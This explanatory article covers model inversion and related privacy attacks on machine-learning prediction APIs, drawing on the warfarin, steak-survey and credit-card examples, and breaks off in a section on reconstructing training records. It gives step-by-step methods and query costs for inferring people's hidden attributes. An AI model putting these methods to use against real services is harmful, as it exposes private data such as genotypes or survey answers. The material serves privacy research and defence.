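# Model inversion attacks on machine-learning APIs: how they work and how the type of model affects them

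## What is a model inversion attack, and what does a prediction API reveal?

A model inversion attack uses the outputs of a trained machine-learning model to infer private data. This may be one fact about a person, such as a genetic marker or a questionnaire answer, or something as large as a picture of a face. Attackers usually reach the model, called the target model, through a prediction API, an interface that lets clients send inputs to a model and receive its predictions.

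In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight commissioned a survey of 553 people to look for a link between how they like their steak and how readily they take risks. One question asked whether the respondent had ever cheated on a significant other, and others covered smoking, age and household income. A decision tree trained on the answers was made available on BigML, a service that hosts models for other people to query. A client who knows all of one respondent's answers except the one about cheating can submit the known answers twice, once with "yes" in the blank and once with "no". The client then checks which version brings the model's prediction closer to the respondent's actual answer to the question that the model predicts. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) tested a version of this attack on the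 332 respondents who had answered both the steak question and the infidelity question. The attack requires no break-in because the service accepts the same queries from any client.

### Three goals under one name

The steak case is an example of attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants to learn one hidden field. Researchers also use "model inversion" for two other goals.

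In class reconstruction, the attacker starts from a class label and produces an input typical of that class. A face-recognition model has one class per person, so the label is a name and the typical input is a picture of that person's face. Success is defined more loosely than in attribute inference, where a guess about a hidden survey answer is right or wrong for a named individual. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* that a reconstructed face need not come close to any particular training photograph, and that human judges usually decide whether it resembles the person. The harm also depends on what a class represents, since a typical member of the class "approved loans" identifies nobody.

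In query-input reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover a record that someone submits for prediction, which may not have been in the training data. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe a bank and a financial-technology company that jointly build a model for credit-card applications. The bank holds each applicant's age and income. The company holds data on their deposits and online shopping habits, which it does not share. The two run the model together on a new applicant, whose data was not used in training, and the bank receives the prediction. The bank also has the trained model, so it can try to work backwards from the prediction to the applicant's deposits. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 25 attacks that exploit model explanations, consider it critical to ask whose data the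 attacker recovers, because a query input can leak from a model that has memorised nothing about it.

Authors use "model inversion" for different attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, applies it to class reconstruction and lists attribute inference as a separate attack. Mehnaz and colleagues do nearly the reverse, using the term on its own to mean attribute inference. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts both as model inversion, and Oksuz and colleagues count attribute inference as partial inversion. *Robust Privacy* (2026) classifies its attack as attribute inference, but the hidden attribute belongs to a user querying the model, so the attack is a small case of query-input reconstruction. Two success rates for "model inversion" may therefore measure different things.

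### Neighbouring attacks

Several other privacy attacks use the same access. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines membership inference as determining whether a complete record the attacker already holds was in the training data. The answer alone can be damaging. NIST gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. Property inference attacks try to learn about the training set as a whole, such as the fraction of records with a sensitive trait.

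In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to build a copy of the model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) therefore classes it as a model-to-model attack, while inversion and membership inference are model-to-data attacks. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) noted that many inversion attacks work better when the attacker has the model itself, so a client who can only send queries may first steal a copy and then invert it.

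The most ambitious related attack is reconstruction of the entire training set. In *SoK*, a survey of such attacks on image models, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) contrast it with membership inference, the decision problem of whether a given record was in the data. Reconstruction is a search problem, since the attacker must produce the records from nothing by searching over every possible combination of pixels. They count class reconstruction as an early attempt at full reconstruction, but also report the objection that it yields only one representative per class. NIST likewise says that inversion produces images similar in meaning to the training images but does not recover the originals.

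### What the API returns

How far any of these attacks can go depends first on what comes back from a query. Take a model that predicts how a person orders steak:

| What the client receives | Example | Access level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | "rare" | Label-only |
| Top confidence score | "rare", 0.62 | Black-box, limited |
| All confidence scores | rare 0.62, medium 0.30, well done 0.08 | Black-box |
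| Explanation | smoking raised the score for "rare" by 0.12 | Black-box, with an extra channel |
| The model as a file | all weights, or the whole tree | White-box |

A confidence score is the probability that a classifier reports for a class. With white-box access, the attacker has the model and can run or inspect it freely. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the scores, and with label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Many authors use "black-box" more broadly, for any access that doesn't include the model itself. For example, *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) divides black-box access into full scores, the top few scores, and labels alone.

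Commercial services have offered everything listed in the table. Tramèr and colleagues surveyed five of them in 2016 and found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned confidence scores, while BigML and PredictionIO let users download models. Google's minimum price was 50 cents per thousand queries, so an attack needing a few thousand queries cost very little. Some defaults now reveal less. Classifiers built with Amazon's Autopilot tool return only the predicted label unless the customer switches on probabilities, according to AWS's *Configure inference output in generated containers*. Other services offer explanations as well as scores. Google Cloud's *Get online inferences and explanations* shows clients how to request an explanation from a deployed model for tabular data.

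APIs that return explanations fit poorly into the usual access levels. Oksuz and colleagues object that "black-box" may describe a service that returns only a label or one that returns the exact gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input feature. In the model extraction experiments they review, a copy of a small image classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, while a copy built from labels needed 1,000. These figures measure how quickly the model can be copied, and only indirectly how much private data leaks. Still, an attacker who can query exact gradients has close to white-box access without seeing the model's parameters. Turning explanations off does not fully prevent this, because an attacker can train a surrogate model, an approximation of the target, and compute explanations from that.

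Services may also publish facts about the model alongside its predictions. BigML released the prior of each survey field (how common each answer was in the training data) and a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicted each class for each true class. Fredrikson and colleagues' black-box attack needs both. Mehnaz and colleagues designed an attack that works without them if the attacker sees confidence scores and knows the person's other answers and true label. Their label-only version did about as well, so withholding confidence scores does not guarantee safety.

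### Three families of model

The broad type of a model, its family, determines how a hidden input affects the output.

A linear model computes a weighted sum. Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, then squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the features of the record, each $w$ is the weight of one feature, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $x_1$ is a yes/no answer with weight 0.8, then changing it from "no" to "yes" adds 0.8 to the sum for every person. For someone whose sum was 0.2, the score rises from 0.55 to 0.73. A feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the output.

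A decision tree asks a series of questions and ends at a leaf. Each leaf holds counts of the training records that reached it, as in this invented example:

```
Smokes?
├─ yes: Ever cheated on a partner?
│        ├─ yes: 12 rare,  3 well done
│        └─ no:  20 rare, 20 well done
└─ no:  15 rare, 45 well done
```

The confidence score for a class is its share of the records at the leaf. A smoker who has cheated gets 0.80 for "rare" and a smoker who has not gets 0.50, so the score reveals a smoker's hidden answer. Non-smokers all reach the same leaf whatever they answered about cheating, so their scores carry no information about it. Fredrikson and colleagues write such a tree as $f(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x)$, where $\phi_i(x)$ is 1 if the record $x$ follows path $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ holds the contents of the leaf at the end of that path. Each record follows only one path, so only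 one term of the sum is nonzero. Some implementations do not report counts. In the trees that Luo and colleagues study, the predicted class gets a score of 1 and the rest get 0. A random forest, the most familiar tree ensemble, trains many trees and scores each class by the fraction of trees that predict it.

A neural network stacks layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and bends them with a non-linear function. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, write one layer as

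$$h^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where $h^{(l-1)}$ is the output of the layer below, $W^{(l)}$ is a table of weights, $b^{(l)}$ is a list of constants, and $f$ is the bending function. The effect of one feature now depends on all the others, and no single weight describes it. But the output changes smoothly enough to have gradients. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, to find out how to adjust them. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the input, which shows how to alter each pixel so that the score goes up. A decision tree offers no such slope, since its output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps.

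The categories of linear and neural models overlap. Softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, is also a neural network with no hidden layers, and Fredrikson and colleagues list it among the neural networks in their experiments on faces.

### How to score an attack

In the steak survey, 82.9% of the 332 respondents answered "no" to the question about cheating. An attacker who ignores the model and guesses "no" for everyone is therefore right 82.9% of the time, but identifies none of the people who answered "yes". The attacker's accuracy, the share of all guesses that are correct, is high simply because "no" is common.

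A rounder example shows what other measures add. Imagine 100 respondents, of whom 80 answered "no" and 20 answered "yes", and five ways of guessing:

| Strategy | Correct "yes" guesses | Wrong "yes" guesses | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | G-mean | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 80% | – | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 20 | 80 | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Fair coin (average) | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
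| Cautious attack | 5 | 0 | 85% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Bolder attack | 12 | 8 | 84% | 60% | 60% | 73% | 0.50 |

Precision is the share of "yes" guesses that are correct. Recall is the share of the true "yes" answers that the attacker finds. Either is easy to inflate alone, as the "always yes" row shows for recall, so Mehnaz and colleagues recommend adding two measures that take account of both kinds of answer. Write TP and FP for correct and wrong "yes" guesses, and TN and FN for correct and wrong "no" guesses. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the success rates on the true "yes" and the true "no" answers:

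$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\cdot\frac{TN}{TN+FP}}$$

Someone who says "yes" at random with probability $q$ gets a share $q$ of the true "yes" answers and a share $1-q$ of the true "no" answers right. The geometric mean of these two shares, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, is never more than one half, so random guessing scores at most 50% however common "yes" is.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures how closely guesses and truth move together:

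$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 for guesses that are always wrong to +1 for guesses that are always right. Random guessing averages about 0. Always guessing the same value makes the formula divide zero by zero, so by convention it also scores 0. An MCC above 0 does not prove that the target model leaked anything, because an attacker with data on similar people might have predicted the answers without the model. Predictions made without the model serve as a comparison called the imputation baseline.

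G-mean and MCC can disagree. The cautious attack misses 15 of the 20 people who answered "yes", so its G-mean is the same as a coin flip's, and its accuracy is only five percentage points above that of always guessing "no". Its MCC is higher, at 0.46, because all five people it names did answer "yes". Those five people's answers are fully exposed. Fredrikson and colleagues' white-box attack on the steak survey had a similar profile, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 21%.

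## How does exhaustive search recover a hidden attribute?

Exhaustive search tries every possible value of a hidden attribute and keeps the one that best fits what the attacker already knows. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method as an attack on a model that predicts how much warfarin, a drug against blood clots, a patient needs. The right dose depends partly on a gene, VKORC1, for which every patient has one of three genotypes: G/G, A/G or A/A. The attacker knows the patient's age, height, other background details and final stable dose, and wants to learn the genotype.

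The attack has four steps:

1. Make three copies of the patient's known record and fill in a different genotype in each.
2. Submit each copy to the model and note the predicted dose.
3. Score each genotype by multiplying two numbers: how well the predicted dose fits the patient's real dose, and the prior of that genotype.
4. Guess the genotype with the highest score.

Write $v$ for a candidate value, $x_v$ for the record with $v$ filled in, $f(x_v)$ for the model's prediction, $y$ for the known outcome and $p(v)$ for the prior. Then

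$$\text{score}(v) = \text{err}(y, f(x_v)) \cdot p(v)$$

The error term, err, measures how compatible the prediction is with the known outcome. The full formula also multiplies by the priors of the known fields, but these are the same for every $v$, so they do not change the ranking.

### Scoring a numerical prediction

A regression model predicts a number, such as a dose. Its errors usually cluster around zero in a bell curve, the Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that researchers often publish alongside the model. Leaving out a constant factor, the score becomes

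$$\text{score}(v) = \exp\left(-\frac{(y-f(x_v))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) \cdot p(v)$$

Suppose a patient takes 28 mg of warfarin a week and the model has a $\sigma$ of 10 mg. All the numbers here are invented:

| Genotype filled in | Predicted dose | Distance from 28 mg | Error term | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 40 mg | 12 mg | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| A/G | 30 mg | 2 mg | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
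| A/A | 20 mg | 8 mg | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The attacker guesses A/G, although G/G is the most common genotype. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives A/G a probability of 46%. A less accurate model would have a larger $\sigma$, which would bring the three error terms closer together and give the prior more influence on the guess.

The score comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a genotype, given what the attacker knows, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the observed dose for someone with that genotype. Picking the value with the highest probability is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer wrong guesses on average.

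The fields in a record may not be independent of one another, but the attacker typically knows only how common each value is, not which values tend to occur together. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore assume independence, which adds the least information, and concede that the attack may perform poorly where this is far from true. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, consider it a very strong assumption. They would replace the overall prior with a conditional one: how common the value is among people who share the target's other characteristics. If 20% of all respondents have cheated on a partner but only 5% of those under 25 have, the attacker should use 5% for a 22-year-old. However, the attacker needs data on similar people to know that figure.

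### Scoring a predicted class

A classifier returns a label, so there is no distance to measure. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues adapted the attack by taking the error term from the confusion matrix:

$$\text{score}(v) = C[y, f(x_v)] \cdot p(v), \qquad C[y,y'] = \Pr[\text{model returns } y' \mid \text{true label is } y]$$

Imagine a model that predicts whether someone eats steak rare or well done. The attacker knows that a respondent eats it rare and wants to know whether they have ever cheated on a partner. One respondent in five has, so the prior for "yes" is 0.2. The model returns "rare" when the attacker fills in "yes", and "well done" when the attacker fills in "no". The guess now depends on how accurate the model is for people who eat their steak rare:

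| Model | Value filled in | Label returned | Error term | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | yes | rare | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| | no | well done | 0.4 | 0.8 | **0.32** |
| Right 90% of the time | yes | rare | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.18** |
| | no | well done | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

With the weaker model, the attacker guesses "no" even though only "yes" produced the true label, because the query raises the probability of "yes" from 20% to 27%, which is still below one half. With the more accurate model, the probability rises to 69%, and the attacker guesses "yes".

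### Why the attack misses rare attributes

In this example, the attacker guesses "yes" only if the model is right more than 80% of the time, which is the prior probability of "no". The rarer the attribute, the more accurate the model has to be for the attacker to guess "yes". For an attribute that one person in a hundred has, the threshold would be 99%.

Even a very accurate model doesn't help the attacker when both values of the hidden attribute return the same label. The error terms are then equal, so the attacker relies on the prior and guesses "no". This happens often. Mehnaz and colleagues attacked a decision tree trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US residents. The tree predicts how happy people are in their marriages, and the hidden attribute was whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Only 2,387 of the 15,235 respondents had exactly one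 answer that returned the true label. The 2015 attack found 131 of the 3,017 people who had answered "yes", a recall of 4%.

Recall is low partly because MAP estimation minimises the total number of wrong guesses, which favours the common answer in doubtful cases. An attacker who cares more about finding the "yes" answers than about avoiding false positives could give the prior less weight or drop it. In the example with the weaker model, an attacker who dropped the prior would compare 0.6 with 0.4 and guess "yes".

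The error term is also easy to get wrong because the 2014 and 2015 papers define it differently. The 2014 paper used the probability that $y$ is the true label given the label the model returned, while the 2015 paper used the probability of the returned label given the true one. For Gaussian errors the two are the same because the bell curve is symmetric, but for a classifier they can rank the candidate values in opposite orders.

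In the marriage model, the tree labelled only 813 of the 4,991 "pretty happy" respondents correctly and called the other 4,178 "very happy". For one of these pretty happy respondents, the tree might return the true label when the hidden attribute is set to "no" and "very happy" when it is set to "yes". Both the label and the prior then favour "no". But the 2015 formula scores "yes" higher, at 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.17 against 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.13, because the tree so often calls pretty happy people "very happy". The 2014 definition gives 0.06 for "yes" and 0.46 for "no". Such reversals may help explain why only 20% of the attack's "yes" guesses in this survey were correct, about the same as the share of people who answered "yes".

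### Using confidence scores instead of the prior

The attack by Mehnaz and colleagues that works without the prior or the confusion matrix is their confidence score-based model inversion attack, or CSMIA. It rests on the idea that the model encountered the person's real record during training, so it should be more accurate and more confident when the attacker fills in the real value. The attacker again submits every possible value and compares the answers with the known true label. There are three cases:

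- If exactly one value returns the true label, the attacker guesses that value.
- If several values return the true label, the attacker guesses the one with the highest confidence score.
- If no value returns the true label, the attacker guesses the one with the lowest confidence score, since high confidence in a wrong label counts against the value that produced it.

The steak example belongs to the first case. The table adds invented confidence scores and two variations, all for a respondent who eats steak rare:

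| | "Yes" filled in | "No" filled in | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | rare, 0.60 | well done, 0.55 | yes |
| Both return the true label | rare, 0.65 | rare, 0.80 | no |
| Neither returns the true label | well done, 0.70 | well done, 0.90 | yes |

CSMIA doesn't use the confusion matrix, so in the original example it guesses "yes" whether the model is right 60% or 90% of the time. Ignoring the prior greatly increases recall. In the marriage survey, CSMIA found about half of the people who had answered "yes", but it also wrongly guessed "yes" for 4,373 others. Jayaraman and Evans tested a compromise that multiplies the confidence score for the true label by the conditional prior. If that score is 0.7 with "yes" and 0.6 with "no", and 20% of similar people answered "yes", the products are 0.14 and 0.48, so the attacker guesses "no".

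Confidence scores could also reveal the hidden value even if the model hasn't memorized anyone's record. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) argue in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that a model learns which value is most common within each class. If most high earners in the training data are married, the model will predict "high income" with more confidence for a married person than for an otherwise identical single person. CSMIA would then guess "married" for nearly every high earner, including the single ones.

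Earlier results fit this account. Mehnaz and colleagues ran CSMIA on a decision tree that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with marital status as the hidden attribute. Their counts show that CSMIA guessed "married" for 99% of the people above the threshold and "single" for 99% of those below it. The attack in effect applied one rule linking income to marriage to everybody.

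### Training a second model on the clear cases

The first case of CSMIA uses only labels. The label-only model inversion attack (LOMIA), also by Mehnaz and colleagues, builds on this to work without any confidence scores:

1. Query the target model with every possible value for every person whose other details and true label the attacker knows.
2. Keep the clear cases, the people for whom exactly one value returned the true label, and record that value as their hidden attribute.
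3. Train a second model, the attack model, to predict the hidden attribute from the other fields and the true label, using only the clear cases.
4. Apply the attack model to everyone.

In the steak example, the attacker would add the respondent to the attack model's training data with the label "yes". Some of these labels are wrong. The census tree produced 9,263 clear cases among 35,222 people, and the recorded marital status was correct for 7,254 of those cases, or 78%. The attacker can't tell which labels are wrong, so they train on all of them.

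LOMIA requires details about many people, whereas CSMIA can target a single record. But LOMIA works well even when some details are missing. Its attack model for the census data was a collection of decision trees in which income accounted for 90% of the fields' total importance. When a tree reaches a question about a missing field, it stops and returns the prediction for that point. The attack worked about as well with nine of the other fields missing as with all of them present, which again suggests that it mostly applies a rule about income.

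The second model is optional. Slokom, de Wolf and Larson (2022), in *When Machine Learning Models Leak*, used the clear cases directly and guessed from the prior for everyone else. Their target was a random forest that predicts whether people in the Netherlands will move house within two years. Gender was a clear case for only 92 of 2,904 people from its training data, but all 92 guesses were right. Among 2,904 people outside the training data, 281 were clear cases and 148 of those guesses were right, little better than chance. Clear cases can therefore be much more reliable for people in the training data than for others, although those from the census tree were less reliable even for people in its training data.

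*Taipan* (2026) describes a later variation, the SDMIA attack, which requires the attacker to start with only a list of the possible values of each field. The attacker submits random records and keeps those for which the model returns a different prediction for each value of the hidden attribute. The attacker then trains the attack model on these records instead of real people's details.

### Counting the queries

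Exhaustive search takes $k$ queries per person to recover one hidden attribute with $k$ possible values, so a yes/no attribute takes two. The Fredrikson attack, CSMIA and LOMIA all need this number, so each took 30,470 queries to attack all 15,235 people in the marriage survey.

Most studies assume, as *Robust Privacy* points out, that the attacker knows every field except the hidden one. If other fields are missing too, the attacker has to try every combination, and the number of queries per person is the product of the numbers of possible values:

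$$\text{queries per person} = k_1 \times k_2 \times \dots \times k_m$$

The Fredrikson attack then adds up the scores of all combinations that contain the same value of the hidden attribute, weighting each by the priors of the other missing fields. CSMIA instead counts how many combinations return the true label for each value, and uses the sum of the confidence scores to break ties. Either way, the cost rises quickly. The table uses the query counts that Mehnaz and colleagues report for the census tree, and prices them at 50 cents per thousand queries, Google's minimum in 2016:

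| Missing besides marital status | Combinations per person | Queries for 35,222 people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 70,444 | $35 |
| Occupation | 2 × 14 = 28 | 986,216 | $493 |
| Capital gain | 2 × 120 = 240 | 8,453,280 | $4,227 |
| Occupation and capital gain | 2 × 14 × 120 = 3,360 | 118,345,920 | $59,173 |

Attackers can save queries in several ways. LOMIA needs no extra queries for missing fields, because its attack model can skip them. Some services, including BigML, accept records with blank fields, so an attacker who wants two attributes can search for each one separately while leaving the other blank. For an age group with four values and a yes/no question about alcohol, that takes 4 + 2 = 6 queries per person instead of 4 × 2 = 8. When there are too many combinations to test, Fredrikson and colleagues suggest trying a random sample of them. To reduce the number of people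 they attack, Kabir and colleagues first query a sample to find the groups in which the hidden attribute affects the confidence scores most strongly, then attack only those groups.

Exhaustive search is impractical for images. The face-recognition models that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked in 2015 take pictures with 10,304 pixels. If each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{10304}$ possible pictures, a number with 3,102 digits. With 256 shades of grey, the number would have more than 24,800 digits. An attacker who starts with only a name knows none of the pixels, and even one who knew all but 30 black-or-white pixels would need more than a billion queries to try every combination.

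The same arithmetic limits attempts to recover whole tables of data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) considers an attacker who tries to rebuild the training data by running a membership inference attack on every possible record. This is feasible only if each field has relatively few possible values. An attacker with fewer resources can test only some of the possible records, but will miss any training record that is not among them.

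### Handling continuous values

Age, weight and income have too many possible values to try, so the attacker divides the range into intervals, or bins. The warfarin data, for example, sort patients into eight age groups. The prior of a bin is the share of people who fall into it. Since the model expects a single number, Kabir and colleagues propose submitting the mean of each bin. To find an income between $0 and $100,000, an attacker might use five bins of $20,000 and submit, perhaps, $10,000, $30,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $90,000. The result is a range, such as $40,000 to $60,000, rather than an exact income.

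Narrower bins can give a more precise answer, but they require more queries and may not help. If the model's output barely changes between $50,000 and $51,000, the two values will have almost the same score, and the attacker will have little reason to prefer one over the other.

### What the model's type can change

Nothing in these algorithms refers to weights, branches or layers. The attacker submits records, reads the outputs and applies the same rule whether the target is a linear model, a tree or a neural network. The black-box attack would therefore make identical guesses against two models of different families if they returned the same outputs and came with the same error statistics. Any difference in how much the families leak to it has to come from those outputs and from how accurate they are. (The white-box attack on BigML's trees is different, since it also uses the number of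 training records at each leaf.)

The attacker can learn about the hidden value from the outputs only if changing that value changes the output. In the earlier example tree, the output never changes for non-smokers, so the Fredrikson attack can only guess from the prior. A linear model's score changes whenever the attribute has a nonzero weight, but the change may be too small to alter the label.

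The other property is how closely the hidden attribute is related to the outcome. The linear warfarin model revealed much about VKORC1 but almost nothing about a second gene. Fredrikson and colleagues also describe a model that only checks whether a single attribute is above a fixed number. Its output carries one bit of information, so if the attribute has a thousand equally common values and the cut-off is in the middle, a correct output still leaves about 500 candidates.

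## What can be recovered from a linear model?

The warfarin model that Fredrikson and colleagues attacked in 2014 was a linear regression, so their results show how well exhaustive search works against linear models.

### The warfarin study

Some patients need ten times as much warfarin as others. Too little may not prevent a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium collected records from 21 sites in nine countries and published a linear regression that predicts the right dose from a patient's genes, background and other medicines. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, which had three researchers on the project, reported that genetic information made the predictions much more accurate.

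Fredrikson and colleagues trained a linear regression on 2,644 of the consortium's patients and set aside 853 others for comparison. The records, already public without names, stood in for similar data that hospitals keep private. In both versions of the attack, the attacker knew the patient's stable dose, the priors and the usual size of the model's errors. In one version, they also knew the patient's age, race, height and weight. In the other, they knew the whole record except for VKORC1 and a second gene, CYP2C9.

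The researchers compared exhaustive search with always guessing the most common genotype, and with a logistic regression trained specifically to predict the genotype:

| Share of patients guessed correctly | VKORC1 | CYP2C9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common genotype | 36% | 75% |
| Exhaustive search using the dosing model | up to 58% | about 75% |
| Model trained to predict the genotype | about 63% | about 75% |

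For VKORC1, the attack came within about five percentage points of the purpose-trained model, even though the attacker had no patient genotypes and training that model requires many. But the 36% baseline is weak because it ignores the patient's race and other known details, which an imputation baseline would use.

VKORC1 leaks because it has a large effect on the dose. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* attributes about 27% of the variation in patients' stable doses to variants of this gene. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the purpose-trained model beat guessing the most common genotype, which is hard to beat because most patients have it. Suppose 75% of patients have the common genotype and 15% have another that lowers the predicted dose from 30 mg to 22 mg a week, while the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg. The attacker will choose the rarer genotype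 only if the real dose is at least five times as likely under it, which means a dose below 6 mg.

The attack was 3 percentage points more accurate on VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for the 853 others. The researchers also found a gap, on average, across 100 other splits of the data. But most of the improvement over guessing also applied to patients whose records were not used in training.

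### Solving for a hidden feature

The warfarin attacker could only estimate probabilities, because a patient's real dose also depends on factors that the model leaves out. But the model's output depends only on the patient's record. In the earlier invented example, each genotype led to a different predicted dose, so if the attacker had seen the model's prediction of 30 mg instead of the real dose, they would have known that the genotype was A/G.

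Luo and colleagues use this idea to attack logistic regression. In their credit-card scenario, the bank uses the model's weights and an applicant's confidence scores to work out the features that the financial-technology company holds.

With two classes, the bank first undoes the function that squeezes the weighted sum into a probability. If $p$ is the score, $s$ is the part of the sum that comes from the known features and the constant, and $w$ is the weight of the hidden feature $x$, then

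$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = s + wx \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - s}{w}$$

The logarithm on the left is called the log-odds. For a score of 0.8, it is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$. If the known features contribute 0.686, the hidden feature must contribute the remaining 0.7. If its weight is also 0.7, its value is 1.0. The bank doesn't have to try any candidate values, so the method works as well for an income as for a yes/no answer.

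A two-class model gives only one equation, which is not enough to find two hidden features. A model with more classes gives more equations. It computes a weighted sum $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the sums into scores with the softmax function:

$$v_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The bank cannot work out the individual sums, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the scores unchanged. But the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when the bank divides one score by another:

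$$\ln\frac{v_k}{v_{k+1}} = z_k - z_{k+1}$$

Each $z$ is a weighted sum of the features, so this is a linear equation in the hidden ones. A model with $c$ classes gives $c-1$ such equations, one for each pair of neighbouring classes. The equations for other pairs are sums of these, so they add no information. The bank can recover up to $c-1$ hidden features exactly if the equations are independent. If two hidden features appear in the same proportion in every equation, the bank can find only their combined contribution.

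Luo and colleagues give an example with three classes. The applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000, and the scores are 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After the bank subtracts the contributions of age and income, two equations remain for the applicant's deposits $D$ and number of online purchases $S$:

$$0.0003D + 0.01S = 2.434$$
$$-0.0002D + 0.03S = -1.511$$

The solution is $D = 8{,}012$ and $S = 3.05$. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the differences come from rounding. In tests on four real data sets, the attack recovered the hidden features exactly whenever there were at most $c-1$ of them. One data set, of signals from electric motors, had 11 classes, so the attack could recover ten features at once.

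### Getting the weights and the score

The attacker needs the model's weights and the target record's scores. The weights are often easy to obtain. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) describes how a client can recover them from a two-class logistic regression through its prediction API. Each query gives one linear equation in the weights, so a model with $d$ features and a constant takes $d+1$ queries. A model with 20 features takes 21 queries, which would have cost about one cent at Google's minimum price in 2016.

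The bank in the credit-card scenario can't query the model this freely, because the other company supplies some of the inputs. *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags, 2022) shows that the bank can instead estimate the missing weights from a few people whose full details it knows, such as employees who agree to help. Data on fewer than ten such people was enough for an effective attack on two data sets with 20 and 24 features.

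The target's scores are harder to get. An ordinary API client sees scores only for the records they submit, and cannot submit the target's record without already knowing the hidden feature. The attack is therefore more realistic for a business partner or anyone else who sees the results of other people's requests.

### Too many unknowns and rounded scores

If there are more unknown features than equations, infinitely many sets of feature values fit the scores. Luo and colleagues choose the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose two unknown features have weights of 0.7 and 0.1 and together contribute 0.7 to the log-odds. If their true values are 0.9 and 0.7, the method returns 0.98 and 0.14, which is close for the feature with the larger weight but far off for the other.

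On real data, the error grew with the share of hidden features, but on some data sets it stayed well below that of random guesses. Jiang and colleagues instead start from a guess and adjust it repeatedly until the model returns the observed scores. With 90% of the features hidden, this reduced the error on two data sets to between a third and a half of the original attack's. Both methods approached random guessing as the share of hidden features rose. An image has thousands of unknown pixels, so attacks on softmax regression models that recognise faces use gradients to find a typical face rather than solving for an exact one.

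Rounding the scores also makes the recovered value less precise. In the two-class example, an attacker who sees 0.800 can place the hidden feature between 0.996 and 1.004. If the API rounds to one decimal place, the true score could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, and the feature anywhere from 0.59 to 1.50. That is a wide range for an income, but if the feature is a yes/no answer coded as 1 or 0, the attacker still knows that the answer is "yes".

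Rounding disrupts the attack more when the attacker must combine several scores. If the API rounds the credit-card scores to two decimals, the attacker calculates deposits of 8,218 and 2.1 purchases. With one decimal, the smallest score becomes zero, which has no logarithm, so the method fails. In tests by Luo and colleagues on two data sets, rounding to three decimals had little effect, while rounding to one made the attack worse than random guessing.

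### Reconstructing a training record

The equation-solving attack recovers features of a record submitted for prediction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) shows that an attacker who has a linear model's parameters and knows all but one of its training records can reconstruct the remaining record in full.

Imagine that a hospital uses three patients' records to predict how many nights someone will stay from the number of medicines they take. The line that fits best is nights = 2.5 × medicines − 1:

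| Patient | Medicines | Nights | Predicted nights | Error | Error × medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
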